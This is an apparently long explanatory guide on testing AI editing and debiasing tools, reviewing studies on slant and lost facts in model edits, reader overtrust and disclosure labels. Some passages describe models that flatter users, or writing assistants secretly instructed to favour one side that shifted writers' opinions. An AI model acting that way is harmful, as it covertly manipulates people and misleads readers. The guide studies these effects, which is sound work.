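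| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

The OpenAI model switched sides less often on most topics but was still very lopsided on gun control. Both models were nearly even on Donald Trump, so a company that tested its tool only on posts about politicians could miss the problem.

Some of these switches are obvious to a human reader. A post with the hashtag "climatechangehoax" mocked the news that ice was cracking in summer, and Ministral turned it into an earnest warning with the hashtag "ClimateAction". Qwen took a question about whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 as president, and rewrote it as a tribute to experience. The models may be missing sarcasm and replacing complaints with cheerful language, which would help whichever side speaks more warmly about a topic. That would fit the shifts towards both religion and feminism, but Tsirtsis and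 colleagues did not test this.

The exact percentages should be read with some caution because the classifiers make mistakes. On the original human texts, they correctly classified about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments. They may also react to vocabulary. Ministral's cheerful version of a post quoting the biblical commandments against murder, adultery and theft scored as much more opposed to atheism (0.065 instead of 0.242), though the author's view of atheism had hardly changed. The same edit dropped the commandment against adultery, an omission that a position score cannot detect. Still, the scores do track real changes in position. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added increasingly conservative viewpoints to the models' instructions, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

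A model's stated opinions don't reliably predict the slant of its edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement about each topic and compared the result with its edits. The correlation was 0.41, so the stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in edit bias. On atheism, the models wrote statements in favour of it but edited posts against it. Even a model that gives balanced answers to a political questionnaire therefore needs an editing test. Any bias in its edits could also grow as edited posts spread through a social network.

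*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used human readers instead of classifiers. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer could correct it. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them.

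With AI, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Much of this shift came from cases where the model had little information, but the problem remained when it only had to rewrite the writer's full paragraph. Across 20 rated qualities, the average distortion was 4.8 points for these rewrites and 10.5 when the model saw only a rating. The writers corrected the AI's version only 23% of the time, mostly with small changes.

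In a follow-up, Röttger and colleagues added 113 words to the instruction, telling the model to preserve the writer's position. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, which was not a statistically significant improvement, so a vendor can't show that its edits are unbiased just by pointing to a line in the prompt. The researchers had more success when they generated several versions and used models trained on readers' ratings to pick the one that seemed closest to the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points, but writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own only 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%.

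### Changed and missing facts

Schlicht and colleagues provide the most useful checklist for this part of the test. Two experienced news editors used it to grade edits of 50 biased sentences from US news. The tools were three conversational models and T5, an older kind of language model that the researchers had trained on Wikipedia's neutrality edits. The table shows how often each tool received the top grade:

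| Top grade for | T5 | Llama 2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing bias | 34% | 86% | 84% | 62% |
| Keeping the facts | 78% | 16% | 38% | 24% |
| Keeping the meaning | 82% | 26% | 32% | 26% |
| Correct grammar | 46% | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| Keeping the author's style | 78% | 10% | 2% | 8% |

T5 did well on facts, meaning and style partly because it removed so little bias. A tool that returned every text unchanged would score perfectly on all three. The conversational models removed far more bias, but they kept all the facts in no more than 38% of their edits. An advertisement for any of these tools could truthfully quote a figure of about 80% and leave out the figure an editor needs.

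The editors found that the models also toned down language that favoured no group. In a sentence about the power of someone carrying a gun, GPT-4 changed "the ultimate power of force" to "a significant level of potential force". Llama 2 once changed "Wilkens" to "Judge Wilkens". The title was correct but was not in the original sentence, so the model must have supplied it from its training data or guessed it, and other additions like this could be wrong.

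These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. The checklist remains more useful, as long as people fill it in rather than models, because the models' grades barely agreed with the editors'.

The edits by Kuo and colleagues were better. With each of the three prompts, human annotators found no remaining bias in about 55% of the paragraphs that had been moderately biased. For extremely biased paragraphs, the figure was 32% with the mildest prompt and 45% with the strongest. GPT-4o mini's ratings of its own edits were far more favorable. The annotators also rated the edited paragraphs as fairly similar to the originals, with average scores from 0.63 to 0.71 on a scale from -2 to 2.

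Similarity is a loose test of accuracy, however, because a paragraph can lose its most important fact and still resemble the original. The strongest prompt practically required this. It told the model to keep all factual information, but contradicted that by also telling it to write that a person "made inappropriate comments" instead of saying that the person used racial slurs against a particular group. In a report of an assault, the slur may be the main evidence that the attack was a hate crime.

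Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, worry about a similar loss in reporting on human rights. They asked GPT-4o to act as an editor at a publishing company and gave it 11 news articles. Six readers then rated the originals and the edits on scales from -3 to 3. The edits tended to move articles towards the middle. Left-leaning articles shifted 0.71 points to the right, and right-leaning ones shifted 0.75 points to the left. Kaeberlein and Alikhani argue that the edits' measured tone can dilute criticism of abuses and push out the voices of the people affected.

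An edit could cause such harm by changing "soldiers shot fleeing villagers" to "villagers died during a military operation", which is calmer but omits who killed them. The ratings give the argument little support, though. On the scale for racial bias, a high score meant that an article supported the group concerned, for instance by quoting its members. Articles that began with a positive score lost only 0.125 points after editing, a change that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.69). Of all the shifts that Kaeberlein and Alikhani tested in the edited articles, only the one in left-leaning articles was statistically significant. The study had only six readers and 11 articles, so it can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs, but it is a good reason to include human rights reporting in a test.

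The readers also rated the edited articles as slightly more factual than the originals, by 0.3 points on average, though nobody had checked whether they were more factual. Asking readers how accurate a text seems therefore cannot replace the list of facts in step 4.

Tools that replace single words lose information in another way. The system that Bernard and colleagues built hides a flagged word before choosing a replacement, so it can't use the word's meaning. This is probably why it changed a soldier's discharge to a graduation, since both words fit a sentence about a person and an institution. The system's detector also made errors. In one Wikipedia sentence, it rated a full stop, "2003", "american" and "ali" as more likely to be biased than the word the editor had changed.

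To measure the quality of the replacements, Bernard and colleagues compared the old and new words in over 1,000 test samples. They reported an average cosine similarity of 0.396, against 0.24 for "vacation" and "holiday", and concluded that most replacements were not synonyms. But a higher similarity should mean that two words are closer, so the conclusion makes sense only if the figures are distances. Even a correct figure would have limited value, because a good replacement for a loaded word shouldn't be an exact synonym, and a closely related word can still be a bad replacement. Checking an edit reliably requires reading the whole sentence.

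### Why the results differ

The studies gave their models different jobs and used different judges:

| Source | Instruction to the model | Judge of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| *Seeing Like an AI* | Apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy to a sentence | Comparison with an editor's changes; crowdworkers |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Draft or improve a post, keeping its meaning | Classifiers |
| Röttger and colleagues | Write, rewrite or improve an opinion paragraph | British readers |
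| Schlicht and colleagues | Remove subjective language from a news sentence | Two news editors with a checklist |
| Kuo and colleagues | Remove racial bias from crime news | Paid annotators; GPT-4o mini |
| Kaeberlein and Alikhani | Edit a news article for a publisher | Six readers |

The most direct conflict is between Kuo and colleagues, who concluded that their edits kept the relevant context, and Schlicht and colleagues, who warned against fully automatic editing. Kuo and colleagues used a newer model, targeted a narrower kind of bias and listed in the prompt what to preserve, so their edits may have been more faithful. But their annotators compared whole paragraphs for similarity, while the news editors in the other study looked for each changed or missing fact. If both groups had judged the same edits, the news editors would probably still have found more problems.

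Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people seem more extreme, whereas Kaeberlein and Alikhani found that it pulled articles towards the middle. The difference in tasks may explain this, since improving an opinion paragraph usually means strengthening its argument, while editing news usually means making the language more restrained. A tool that handles both might therefore widen the differences in slant among opinion columns and narrow them among news reports, so the tester should report the two separately.

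The choice of judge can also make edits look biased when they aren't. Kaeberlein and Alikhani compared their readers' ratings with those of an LLM-based tool for assessing media bias. The tool matched the readers' political ratings only 21% of the time and rated almost every neutral article as left-leaning. A vendor who used it to check finished edits would wrongly conclude that an unbiased editing tool leaned left. Comparing scores before and after the edit reduces this risk, unless the scorer reacts to tone or vocabulary instead of position.

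No two of these studies used the same texts, model and judges, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from each. In practice, it matters more to a buyer that each result applies to a particular model with a particular prompt, because vendors often change both without renaming the product. A buyer should keep the test texts private, so that the vendor can't tune the tool to them, and rerun the whole test after every update.

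## Measuring how far readers trust AI-edited content

These tests measure how well a tool edits, but overtrust also depends on how well readers think it edits. Suppose an audit finds slant in 30 of every 100 articles that a tool has edited. Readers who expect slant in 10 trust the tool too much, while those who expect it in 60 trust it too little and may dismiss fair articles.

Researchers rarely ask for such an estimate. They usually ask how biased, accurate or trustworthy a text seems. Readers' answers can depend on a label saying that AI worked on the text, or on the text itself, which may sound fair whoever wrote it. The crowdworkers who preferred GPT-4's heavier edits saw no label, so their preference was based on the text alone. Most experiments on trust in AI instead change the label and keep the text the same.

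### The machine heuristic and the hostile media effect

When people don't know how a source works, they fall back on mental shortcuts. In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar described one of these, the machine heuristic, in which people assume that machines are more objective and accurate than humans. A reader who relies on it may think that an article edited by software must be fair because software has no political loyalties or grudges. That reader overlooks the people who chose the training texts and wrote the prompt, and the shifts in position that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured.

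The shortcut also has a negative version. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* contrasts two groups of users, those who think machines are more accurate and precise than people and those who think machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgements. A debiasing tool could trigger either belief, because it can search text for loaded words without tiring but must also judge whether a harsh word is justified.

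A tester can measure how strongly a reader believes in machines with the seven-item scale from *Machine heuristic* (2024). Its developers surveyed 270 people with open questions, used answers from another 448 to work out which items belonged together, and checked the result on 411 more. They identified six sets of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Since the list includes both "fair" and "rigid", the same person may well expect a machine to treat everyone alike and to overlook what matters in a particular case.

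The hostile media effect lowers trust in any news, whoever edits it. Partisans tend to see neutral or balanced coverage as biased against their own side, a tendency Feroz and Kunst describe as robust across topics, media formats and countries. If a report gives three paragraphs to each side of the shelter dispute, a councillor who wants to close the shelter may remember the three paragraphs of emotional appeals, while a campaigner who wants to keep it open may remember the three about saving money. Readers may therefore rate a fair edit as biased. A tester who recruits readers from only one side can't tell whether their complaints reflect the text or their own loyalties.

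An AI label might weaken this effect, since readers who suspect a journalist of hidden motives may not suspect a program of them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them, and so resist opposing views less. This would make readers more open to fair and slanted tools alike.

### Signs of overtrust

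For *Action, Ease & Personalization* (2026), Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues at the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 53 people in India and the United States who used AI chatbots at least once a week and followed the news. The interviewees shared their screens and explained what they were doing. One American said that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and concluded that they couldn't give biased information. An Indian interviewee called them "nothing but a library". Some assumed that an answer with links to sources with different viewpoints must be a "neutral truth". Many of the Indian interviewees used chatbots to escape the bias of the mainstream media, although the models behind the chatbots were trained largely on those media.

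Only one of the 53 people, an American, wondered how much each source had contributed to an answer. This person wanted Fox News and CNN weighted equally rather than, say, 70% to 30%. For most of the others, the presence of links was enough. One said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

Interviewees checked answers mainly when the stakes were high or when an answer contradicted what they already believed. This habit is a particular problem for edited news, because if a tool slants an article towards a reader's own opinion, the result feels right and the reader has no reason to look for the original. Well over half of the interviewees had received inaccurate information from a chatbot at least once but kept using it.

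Other interviewees did worry about bias in AI, and one called chatbots a "black box". Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that their interviews can't show how common any of these views are, and they interviewed only regular users, who presumably like chatbots more than most people do. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), reported similar answers from 20 people interviewed by researchers at Northwestern University. These interviewees described using AI as less biased than going to a publisher, but knew its answers were imperfect. Some reasoned that if they could trust CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited CNN. Readers could easily trust an AI edit on the website of a newspaper they like for the same reason.

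Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, measured the influence of AI verdicts in an experiment with 1,000 people. Each participant rated, from 0 to 10, the accuracy of 21 political headlines. A control group saw no credibility label. The other groups saw bias ratings from the service Ground News, the same ratings with left and right reversed, or a ChatGPT assessment on a scale from "accurate" to "inaccurate".

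People's ratings of a headline's accuracy closely followed ChatGPT's assessment of it. The assessments raised ratings about equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives. The Ground News ratings had less effect on conservatives, and people tended to discount them on headlines from the opposing political side. Hoq and colleagues suggest that people see the AI as more neutral. The numbers of likes and shares under the headlines made no significant difference.

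Despite the paper's title, the Ground News ratings raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did, though ChatGPT's assessments raised willingness to share more. The Ground News ratings also described which way the coverage leaned, while ChatGPT's assessments covered whether the headline was accurate, which is what readers had to rate. Isolating trust in AI would require presenting the same verdict once as ChatGPT's and once as a human organization's.

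Following a correct verdict is sensible, so readers show overtrust only when they follow a wrong one. Hoq and colleagues tested this by reversing the Ground News ratings, but they did not reverse ChatGPT's. Even the reversed ratings raised average perceived accuracy above the control group's. Apparently an official-looking label can make news seem more credible whether or not the label is correct.

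*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on flattery, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the user's behaviour as justified in half of the conversations and unjustified in the other half, so neither version was neutral. People who talked to the approving version rated it 8% higher for qualities such as reliability and 9% higher for qualities such as integrity, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

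Some participants described the flattering AI as "objective" and "fair", or as giving "helpful guidance free from bias". People who received critical answers mentioned objectivity about as often, so these descriptions are not strong evidence that people mistake flattery for neutrality. Participants in both groups seem to have assumed the AI was neutral before they read its answers.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports that other experiments did find a difference. Participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as biased, though the chatbots were equally biased in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues counted only people who mentioned objectivity without being asked, so they may have missed a difference that a direct question would reveal. Either way, a publisher shouldn't rely on readers to report slant that favours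 the readers' own views.

### Labels that lower trust or change nothing

Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, found that telling readers AI had written an article lowered their trust in it, which suggests that readers don't generally believe in machines. They had 1,483 Americans read one of three stories that a start-up's AI had written in 2023, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the president's son. Participants saw a label disclosing that AI had written the story, a list of the articles the AI had drawn on, both, or neither.

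The AI label lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. It did not significantly change how accurate or fair people thought the article was. The loss was largest among people who trusted the news most, and it appeared only among those who knew more about how newsrooms work. The label didn't raise trust among people who distrusted the news, though they would have the most reason to welcome a machine. Most of the loss disappeared when readers also saw the list of sources.

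The label's real effect may be somewhat larger than measured. Toff and Simon published the stories under the invented name "Intelligent Press", and 18.6% of the people who left a comment without having seen the label mentioned AI. Some of them probably suspected that AI was involved, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups. Over 80% of participants, with or without the label, wanted news organizations to disclose their use of AI, so outlets that do this risk losing trust for something most readers want.

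*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), by Prajod, Cools and colleagues, is the more relevant experiment for debiasing tools because half of its articles were written by humans and lightly edited by ChatGPT. The other half were largely AI-written. Forty people each read 12 short articles in three sessions, with no disclosure, one line about the use of AI, or a detailed statement. The single line did not change trust. The detailed statement lowered both trust and the share of readers who said they would subscribe, even though it included an assurance that a human had reviewed the article.

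The amount of detail may not be the only cause. For the lightly edited articles, the detailed statement also described a larger role for AI. It listed help with structure, language and fact-checking, while the single line mentioned only an extra layer of editing before publication. With 40 participants, it would be hard to separate the two explanations. Still, about two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed statement.

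Prajod and colleagues also measured what readers did. After each article, participants could use a token to see its source, and they believed their tokens were limited. They checked sources least without a disclosure, more with the single line, and most with the detailed statement. For publishers, this shows that a short notice can make readers more careful without measurably reducing trust in the outlet. In later interviews, though, participants said they had checked sources mainly out of interest in the topic and only secondarily because of doubts, so a check doesn't necessarily indicate distrust.

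In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet with an accurate or inaccurate claim, posted by either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Overall, participants rated both sources about equally for credibility, objectivity, bias and accuracy. Ratings differed only among people who strongly believed in the machine heuristic. The researchers looked for this difference after seeing the main results, so it needs a fresh test.

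People who believed in the heuristic also rated news as more credible and less biased overall, not just when the source was a bot. Either the belief now affects how people see news in general, or the scale partly measures how trusting people are. Jung and colleagues argue that as AI becomes normal, people notice whether a source is human or machine but no longer judge the two differently.

Another explanation is that opposing beliefs about AI cancel out. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes an experiment in which Mengqi Liao, Sundar and colleagues showed 291 Americans six headlines in a simulated social media feed and attributed the fact-checks to either AI or humans. On average, participants trusted the two about equally. They thought AI was objective and accurate, but trusted it less because they thought it lacked human judgement.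 They trusted AI more to spot suspicious wording, and humans more to piece together evidence from several sources.

An average of zero can therefore hide strong opinions. If half the readers of an AI-edited newspaper trust the tool too much and the other half too little, the survey average will show no problem, even though the first half overlook real slant and the second half reject good edits. Liao thinks such opposing beliefs also explain why earlier comparisons of AI and human fact-checkers gave inconsistent results. Testers should look at the spread of the answers as well as the mean.

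### Less biased but less trusted

*Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read political news by a human or a bot journalist. Participants expressed more trust in the human but thought the bot was less biased. They also found a story and its outlet less credible the further the outlet's politics were from their own, as the hostile media effect predicts.

These answers are consistent, because a reader may believe that a program has no reason to favour either side in the shelter dispute and still doubt that it would detect a councillor's lie about the costs. Trust depends on competence and accountability as well as impartiality. In a Reuters Institute survey cited by CJR, an average of only 12% of respondents felt comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The other 88% do not necessarily think such news is politically slanted.

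A single question about trust would miss this difference, so a tester should ask readers separately how biased the article is, how accurate it is, and how far they trust the outlet and the tool. Otherwise a vendor could advertise that readers find AI-edited articles less biased, while the newspaper that bought the tool loses subscribers without knowing why. Similarly, a fall in trust after an outlet discloses its use of AI does not necessarily mean that readers are on their guard against slant. Toff and Simon's participants judged the articles themselves no more harshly than before.

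None of these experiments tested how readers respond to a claim that AI has removed the bias from a text. Researchers told readers only that AI had written, edited, scored or fact-checked something. A claim of debiasing might trigger the machine heuristic more strongly than a plain "AI-edited" label, or it might make readers suspicious. A company that plans to print such a claim should test its exact wording first.

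### Softer words and new framing

Even without a label, an edit can change how much readers trust a text. The two experiments by Feroz and Kunst test this by having participants judge headlines without knowing that an AI had edited some of them. The experiments also help show whether the hostile media effect comes purely from partisans' own loyalties, since a good edit should reduce the bias they see only if they are reacting to the text.

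Feroz and Kunst first had 121 conservatives rate 20 opinion headlines from MSNBC, then chose the ten that those readers trusted least. Each participant in the main experiments read all ten, in a random mix of original and edited versions. The first experiment tested the milder words on 176 Republicans, and the second tested the conservative framing on 176 conservatives and 172 liberals.

Feroz and Kunst also created simulated readers. For each human participant, they gave o3-mini, the model that had made the edits, a description with the same age, gender, race and attitudes, and asked it to answer as that person. The table shows how much the edits changed the ratings, in points on seven-point scales:

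| Rating | Milder words, human Republicans | Milder words, simulated Republicans | New framing, human conservatives | New framing, simulated conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | -0.09 | -0.44 | -0.34 | -0.96 |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Tells the whole story | -0.01 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.50 |

Milder words produced no statistically significant changes among human participants, but all the other changes in the table were significant. Across both parties, participants in the second experiment were also 0.19 points more open to considering the columnist's view when they read the new framing. Liberals even trusted MSNBC's new versions in the conservative style slightly more than the originals, by 0.16 points.

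Partisans' sense of bias therefore depends at least partly on the text, and more on how it frames the issue than on a few strong words. The effect was modest, even though Feroz and Kunst had chosen headlines with plenty of room for improvement, and it would probably be smaller on milder ones. Readers of a full article might also notice a mismatch between a calm new headline and the angry column below it. Nobody has yet run the reverse experiment, in which liberals read edited headlines from Fox News.

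The simulated readers would have badly misled a vendor, because they responded to the milder words on every measure, while real Republicans responded on none. Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five more OpenAI models, and all of them produced the same error. Newer models were no more accurate. In the second experiment, GPT-5 overestimated the effects the most on three of the four measures. Three of the six models also predicted that liberals would react badly to the new framing.

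In the second experiment, the models also wrongly predicted that the new framing would work best on people with a strong political identity. Among the human participants, strength of identity made no difference, and the edits worked best on people with little trust in the media. A publisher who relied on the simulation would have aimed the product at the wrong readers. Newer models have since surpassed all six and may predict people's responses better, but a vendor who uses simulated readers should have to show that they match real ones on the same texts.

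Higher trust does not prove that a text has become less slanted. Conservatives may have responded to the new framing because the writer sounded more like them. Feroz and Kunst distinguish removing the cues that reveal a text's political side from making the text more accurate or less slanted. They call the method "dual-use" because the same edit would also make readers more receptive to a false claim, and they recommend reframing only content that somebody has already checked.

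Readers can trust an edited text more even when it isn't neutral. Suppose a tool changes the headline "Mayor's cruel plan will shut the city's only shelter" to "Some residents raise concerns about plan to consolidate shelter services". The mayor's supporters will probably trust the second version more. But it omits that the city has only one shelter and describes the closure as consolidation, so it favours the mayor more than a plain report would. A rise in trust on one side can be a sign of slant, so the tester should reread the edits when this happens.

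### Crossing the label with the content

To find out whether an AI label makes readers overlook slant, a tester has to vary both the label and the content. Jung and colleagues' experiment did this with accurate and inaccurate claims. A test of a debiasing tool could use the same design with balanced and slanted texts.

The tester prepares two articles about the shelter with the same length and the same calm tone. One is balanced, while the other leaves out the strongest argument of one side. People from both sides of the dispute, who see no labels, confirm the difference beforehand by comparing the articles with a full list of the facts and arguments. Each participant then reads one article, chosen at random, under a line that says either that a human editor or that an AI tool has edited it for neutrality. The participant rates its bias from 1 (none) to 7 (extreme). Here are invented averages:

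| Label | Balanced text | Slanted text | Difference that readers notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human editor | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| AI tool | 2.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Effect of the AI label | -0.4 | -0.7 | -0.3 |

The AI label makes both articles seem less biased, but it has a larger effect on the slanted one, so the difference in bias that readers perceive shrinks from 1.8 to 1.5. Readers become slightly worse at telling a fair text from an unfair one, which is the harm that a buyer should worry about. A tester who used only the balanced article would miss this harm and conclude that the label helps, because reducing undeserved suspicion of that article may be an improvement.

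If the label had lowered both ratings by 0.5, the difference would have stayed at 1.8, and readers would have told the articles apart as well as before. But a reader who dismisses any article rated above 4.5 would reject the slanted text under the human label, at 4.8, and accept it at 4.3. The tester should therefore report all four averages and the differences between them.

Small studies will usually miss the change that matters most, which is readers becoming less discerning. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each person rates one article, and the tester wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, detecting the label's average effect of 0.55 points takes about 230 people. Detecting the 0.3-point loss in the difference takes about 3,100. On these assumptions, an experiment the size of Jung and colleagues' could show whether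 an AI label changes ratings overall, but probably not whether it makes readers less discerning. Having each participant rate several articles would reduce the number of people needed.

Several additions would make the test more useful:

- **Slant in both directions, with readers from both sides.** The tester can then compare texts that favour the reader with texts that don't. If people mainly notice bias against themselves, the label may do most harm where the slant is in the reader's favour.
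- **Several topics.** A result from one pair of articles may depend on something peculiar to that pair.
- **A version with no label.** Without it, a gap between the labels could mean that readers trust the AI or that they distrust human editors.
- **The machine heuristic scale, before the articles.** The tester should decide in advance to compare people with high and low scores, so that the result doesn't depend on a search through the data afterwards.
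- **A button that shows the original article.** Counting how many people press it measures caution more directly than a question about trust, as the tokens did for Prajod and colleagues.

At the end, participants should estimate how many of the tool's next 100 edits will still be slanted. If they answer 10 and the audit found 30, they trust the tool too much, and the publisher can tell them the audit's figure and ask again. A slanted text may still persuade people who have seen a warning about it, so better estimates would not prove that the slant no longer influences readers.

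## Estimating the effect of hidden slant on opinions

A tester could find out whether a tool's slant changes opinions by randomly giving half of the readers a balanced edit and half a slanted one, then asking everyone their opinion on the issue. Nobody seems to have done this with a debiasing tool. For now, estimates have to come from mathematical models of how opinions spread and from related experiments, in which people read AI summaries, argued with a chatbot or wrote with a slanted assistant.

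Of these, reading a slanted summary is the most like reading a slanted edit. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results about debated health topics. Some pages included an AI summary stressing benefits, others included one stressing harms, and a control group saw no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction of their slant. Summaries stressing benefits had more effect on people who trusted AI and on people who knew little about the topic, but neither factor significantly changed the effect of summaries stressing harms.

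Because the control group saw no summary, this result combines the effect of slant with the effect of extra information. The summaries also emphasized one side, whereas most edits change an article less drastically. A quarter of a standard deviation is therefore probably a high estimate of the effect of one edited article.

### When people expect the AI to be biased

If readers are open to an AI's arguments because they think it is neutral, telling them that it is biased should make it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a study in which 2,144 Americans discussed economics with ChatGPT. Each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The model had three rounds to change their minds, with instructions to be persuasive but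 truthful.

Before the conversation, a control group saw a blank waiting screen, and a second group read a general message about bias in AI. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth group read a similar warning, plus facts about political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, next to a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

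In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by only 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The version of the warning without Altman reduced persuasion by 23%. The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who gave up their belief completely, from 34.4% to 22.1%.

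The model had the same instructions in every group, so the difference between groups began with what people believed about it. Part of ChatGPT's influence evidently depends on people not seeing it as a political opponent. But 72% of the persuasion remained even after the strongest warning, so perceived neutrality can't be the main reason the arguments worked. The AI in the study also argued openly for a position in conversation. Readers of an edited article see no such argument, so the 28% reduction may not apply to them.

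The warnings worked whether or not they were right about the model's overall slant. Republicans read that the training data leaned left, Democrats read that it leaned right, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. Since ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' consensus, the warnings also made it less effective at correcting people's mistakes. Someone could use the same method to discredit a fair debiasing tool.

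The general message made no measurable difference. Persuasion was about 2% lower than in the control group, with a margin of error from roughly 17% lower to 12% higher. The message was hardly a warning, since it told people that AI systems "are designed to provide balanced responses" and that companies work to reduce bias, and then added that some limitations remain. The result is therefore weak evidence that people ignore warnings that don't name an opponent.

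*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general warning that LLMs can have motives beyond accuracy, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, the researchers used GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 to try to change participants' views on housing or on one of 15 other political questions. The warning cut persuasion by 46%. Also telling some participants in the second experiment which way the model would argue gave no significant extra protection.

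The two studies differ in several ways, but the wording of the warnings seems the most likely reason for their conflicting results on general warnings. People became more resistant when they had a reason to think the AI might be trying to change their minds, while a reminder that AI is imperfect had little effect. A notice saying that a tool "aims for neutrality but may make mistakes" is much more like DiGiuseppe and Robison's ineffective message than Orchinik and Rand's warning.

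Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in generative AI, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning lowered trust in chatbots slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations. This gives publishers a reason to explain how AI can slant a text instead of attacking the company that made the AI.

### Opinions that shift during writing

A slanted tool may also change the opinions of the person writing with it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). They built a word processor with an AI that suggested how to continue a sentence, and secretly instructed the AI to favour one side.

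*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the shift can't come only from learning new arguments.

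Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of assisted writers who accepted none of the suggestions. Because these writers chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions, this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups. Still, a newsroom can't assume that a tool hasn't influenced a journalist who rejects its wording.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people stated their opinions and, weeks later, wrote about one of four topics. *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Cornell University's account in Neuroscience News, reports that the assistant leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons. If someone typed "In my view", it might add that the death penalty "should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment". The opinions of people who used the assistant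 again moved towards its side, while the opinions of people who wrote without it did not change.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", even though every assistant had instructions to favour one side. Some of them may have already agreed with the suggestions. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them, so a vendor can't rule out an effect on opinion by asking users whether they noticed one.

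In the second experiment, neither warning some participants about the bias before they wrote nor telling others immediately afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. The researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so they don't know whether the change lasts or whether months of use would increase it.

### Writers who approve the distortion

A person who reviews the AI's text before publication might still catch the slant, but the British writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues changed only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, despite instructions to edit each one until it reflected their opinion. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said that it expressed their opinion better.

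Yet the same writers objected to some of what the AI did. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acceptability of AI making their political stance seem more extreme at only 35, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer and 73 for making it more informative. Writers may not notice that a paragraph has become more extreme when it has also become clearer.

Readers misjudged the writers of the paragraphs as well as their opinions. On a 100-point scale, they rated writers who had used AI 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry than those who had not. They also thought the writers who had used AI were better educated and richer. The odds of a reader placing a writer in a higher category were 5.3 times as high with AI for education and 4.4 times as high for income.

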